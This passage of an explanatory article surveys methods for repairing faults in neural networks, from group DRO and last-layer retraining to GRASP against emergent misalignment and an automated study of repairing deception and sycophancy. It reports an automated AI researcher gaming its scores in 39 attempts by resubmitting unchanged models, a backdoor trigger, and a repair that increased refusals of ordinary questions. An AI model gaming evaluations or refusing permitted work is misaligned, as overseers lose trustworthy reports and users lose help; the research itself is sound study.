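Editing a prompt is the easiest of these interventions, but it can only identify what triggers a fault. Neutralising a feature shows that the network uses it, but not which training data produced it. Only retraining can establish that particular data caused a fault, and the language models retrained for this purpose have been thousands of times smaller than the OpenAI models with the goblin fault.

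## Does finding the cause make it possible to repair the model?

Finding the cause often makes repair possible when the fault is a shortcut. A developer who knows that a bird classifier relies on the background can usually make it more accurate on the birds it gets wrong. Some repairs require a label for the background of every training picture, others need only a small balanced set of examples, and a few recent ones need no such labels.

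### When every training example has a group label

The simplest repair is to rebalance the data. On Waterbirds, a developer can show the network all four combinations of bird and background equally often, so that each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times as often as before. In the cow example, the background of a rebalanced dataset would predict the label correctly only half the time, so the best predictor would use the animal's shape.

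Sagawa and colleagues compared this with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which changes the loss instead of the data. If L_g(w) is the average loss on group g, training looks for the weights w that minimise

max over g of L_g(w).

In practice, the program gives each group a weight that grows while the group's loss is high, and multiplies each gradient step by the weight of the example's group. A group that remains difficult therefore gets more and more influence, whereas rebalancing fixes each group's share in advance. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for ordinary training differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers searched over more settings.

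| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Rebalanced groups | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

Group DRO helped much less with standard settings. It reached 76.9% on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it did no better than ordinary training. The networks had fitted almost every training example, so the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had little left to reduce. It worked well only when the researchers stopped training early or penalised large weights heavily, which kept the network from memorising the exceptions. The heavy penalty was harmful without group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with the penalty scored 21.3% on the worst group, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

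Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant they tuned. The added term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 pictures as for the largest group, of 3,498. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 84.6% to 90.5%.

These repairs lower average accuracy on data like the training data. On Waterbirds, it fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. This is expected because the repaired network uses the background less.

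### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. If the last layer gives the bird feature a weight of 1 and the background feature a weight of 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Swapping the two weights changes the score to 3 − 1 = 2, so the network classifies the bird correctly using the same features.

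In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried this repair on real networks. They trained a network normally, discarded its last layer and fitted a new one to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI. Retraining the last layer took only minutes on one graphics processor, even with over a million images.

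The repair could work only because the network had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal pictures scored 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. When the training data contained no exceptions, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have taught them a good deal about birds, but the researchers found similar results on other data without pretraining.

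Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on their paired pictures used the digit and not the car or truck below it. Kirichenko and colleagues qualified this finding by repeating that kind of experiment with several pairings. When the digit always predicted the label, the network's answers depended entirely on the digit. A new last layer could classify the lower picture accurately if it showed clothing or another digit, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the new layer could classify all three kinds of picture. A network can therefore represent a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

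Retraining the last layer cannot fix everything. Researchers use pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin to measure how often a network classifies by shape instead of texture. An ordinary ImageNet network chose the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with the natural texture removed raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

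*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method also needs examples in which the shortcut fails. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later variant that does without group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

### Do specialised methods beat ordinary training?

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested classifiers on a kind of image absent from their training data, such as sketches after training on photographs. Carefully tuned ordinary training performed as well as methods designed for this problem, so some of the reported progress had probably come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines.

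Later tests on data with known groups support part of that conclusion. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that balancing classes or groups did as well as the best specialised methods, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison is a little less favourable to balancing. Ordinary training on a balanced subset reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%, but only 68.9% on MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 77.7%. They also cite a 2022 study in which ordinary training produced features about as good as those from group DRO.

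Ordinary training on unbalanced data still does far worse on Waterbirds than any of these repairs, but the repairs use examples that someone has marked as exceptions, which ordinary training lacks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's methods had no examples from the new kind of data, which may be why they gained so little. Idrissi and colleagues report that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them. A developer with only a few labels should therefore first use them to measure worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues would also train on them.

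### Removing a concept and retraining

Even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds, a person may still recognise a background concept inside the model. Neutralising such concepts helped Chen, Li and Peng's classifier identify waterbirds on land. However, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) found in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that removing concepts can also make a model worse.

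A concept bottleneck model scores an image on a list of recognisable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "beach", and computes its answer from those scores. Six people reviewed the concepts in two such models and removed those they considered irrelevant to the bird. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
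| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Concepts removed, then CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Post-hoc CBM had only 10 to 30 concepts. Enouen and Galhotra think these mostly described the background rather than the bird, so removing the background concepts left little. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back through other background concepts. After one model lost "beach", "sea" and "forest", its new top concepts included "water" and "bamboo".

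CBDebug, their own method, uses the removed concepts to rebalance the data. It records how strongly each training picture activates these concepts and pairs the scores with the picture's label. It then shuffles the labels and trains a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. If the classifier gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the picture gets the weight η/(1 − η). A waterbird on land is rare in the real data but common after shuffling, so its η might be 0.8 and its weight 4. CBDebug also adds removed concepts to typical pictures, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water, so that the background predicts the label less well.

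The method assumes that people can recognise the misleading concepts and that each one is misleading for every class. Its 51.9% result also has a large standard deviation, 16 points across the six people's sessions. Reweighting without the blended images did slightly better on that model.

### Editing one layer with a clean copy

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, need as little as one example, but it must come in two versions, with and without the misleading feature. Their method changes a layer's weights W so that the corrupted picture produces the output that the clean one would have produced:

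W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Here k is the layer's input for the corrupted picture, and C summarises the layer's inputs for other pictures. Including C keeps the outputs for those pictures nearly unchanged. The program searches for the vector Λ that brings the output for the corrupted picture close to the output for the clean one. It chooses the layer where an edit should help most by applying integrated gradients along a path from the corrupted picture to the clean one.

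In one test, the researchers trained a skin-lesion classifier on pictures in which some benign lesions had coloured patches beside them. The classifier was right on 87.5% of test pictures with patches and 61.5% of those without. After an edit that used ten pairs, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The edit removed the advantage that the patches gave but did not make the classifier better at judging lesions.

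The method assumes the network was trained on both clean and corrupted pictures, so it already responds correctly to the clean ones. Someone also has to make the clean copies, which for the lesions meant covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture.

### Blocking an unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is harder to repair with labels, because nobody expected insecure code to change a model's answers about society. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that needs no labels for the unwanted trait:

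1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest single pattern in ΔW, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1.
3. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on the same data, removing that pattern from every gradient G: G ← G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The second round cannot strengthen the pattern, but it doesn't delete what the original model already had there. The method works only if the strongest pattern is the unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the trait pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, that the task is varied enough to spread its changes over many directions, and that the trait is unlikely enough under the original model to dominate the update. They chose data sets where these assumptions were plausible. Where the assumptions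 don't hold, the method could block part of the task instead.

When a 32-billion-parameter model was trained to write insecure code with ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. With GRASP, 0.0% were, and the model still wrote insecure code 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The test used 100 answers to each of eight questions, so the true misalignment rate with GRASP on those questions could still be about 0.4%.

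A test with real text from Reddit gave a less clear result. Fine-tuning a small model on financial advice from mostly right-leaning posts raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP reduced it to 0.397. GRASP also raised the score for financial content from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5. But the original model had scored 1.69, so the developer would have done better on both measures by not fine-tuning.

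### Searching for repairs automatically

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 looks for repairs by trial and error. The study, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The copies could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

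Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. If a model scored b before training and s afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the share of the gap closed was

(s − b)/(1 − b).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The system's objective was to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

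Chen and colleagues also checked for side effects on general knowledge, school arithmetic and following instructions. They rejected a method if the confidence interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's. This check could miss a small loss, or damage to an ability that none of the three tests measured, such as programming.

To test whether the repairs generalised, the researchers used a benchmark that Claude never saw, audits with Petri, and models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For each of the ten faults, the model repaired with the top method outscored the untreated model on the hidden benchmark, and the repaired models did better in almost all of the Petri audits. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a repair that generalised, as one would expect if the score is only a proxy.

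For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, but Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Claude's score was the best of about 150 scored methods, so part of its lead is luck, as with the laboratory that picks the best of 1,000 models. The size of the lead also depends on whether Claude is compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%. It puts Claude's lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

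A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, Claude resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise its score. None of the 39 was used as a reported result.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But in this experiment the system had optimised the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

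All ten faults had benchmarks before the study began. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that is hard for people to check, where automated work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### Telling a repair from a suppressed symptom

A higher score on the test that revealed the fault is weak evidence of a repair, because the developer has usually tried several fixes and kept the one that scored best. Testing on new data avoids this bias, and is more informative if the data vary the fault. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues did this with a network trained to give a wrong label whenever a small trigger pattern appeared in the picture. They repaired it using one picture with the trigger in the bottom right corner. Before the repair, the trigger almost always worked. Afterwards, it worked 6% of the time in that corner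 and about 9% of the time elsewhere.

Testing a repaired model on related tasks shows how widely the repair applies. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a classifier's last layer on images of objects with random backgrounds, and the classifier also improved on objects set against paintings. It improved only slightly on drawings and other renderings of the objects, where the background was not the main difficulty.

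A repair should leave the model's other behaviours unchanged. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and then, instead of retraining it, suppressed the unwanted direction each time it answered. Misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.3%, a slightly lower rate than with GRASP. But the model refused 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP, and engaged with only 33% of medical ones. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from the model answering fewer questions.

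A fault can also return after a repair. OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins left the habit in the weights, so it could reappear wherever the instruction is missing. Further training can undo even a change to the weights. In the insecure-code experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a version of their method that located the unwanted direction from labelled answers. After one pass through the data, the repair seemed to have worked, with 0.6% of coherent answers misaligned. After a second pass the figure was 3.3%, not far below the unrepaired model's 4.0%, apparently because the extra training had produced the same trait through other directions.

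GRASP's figure stayed at 0.0% through a second and third pass, but the block was active the whole time, so this result does not show what would happen in later training without the block. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
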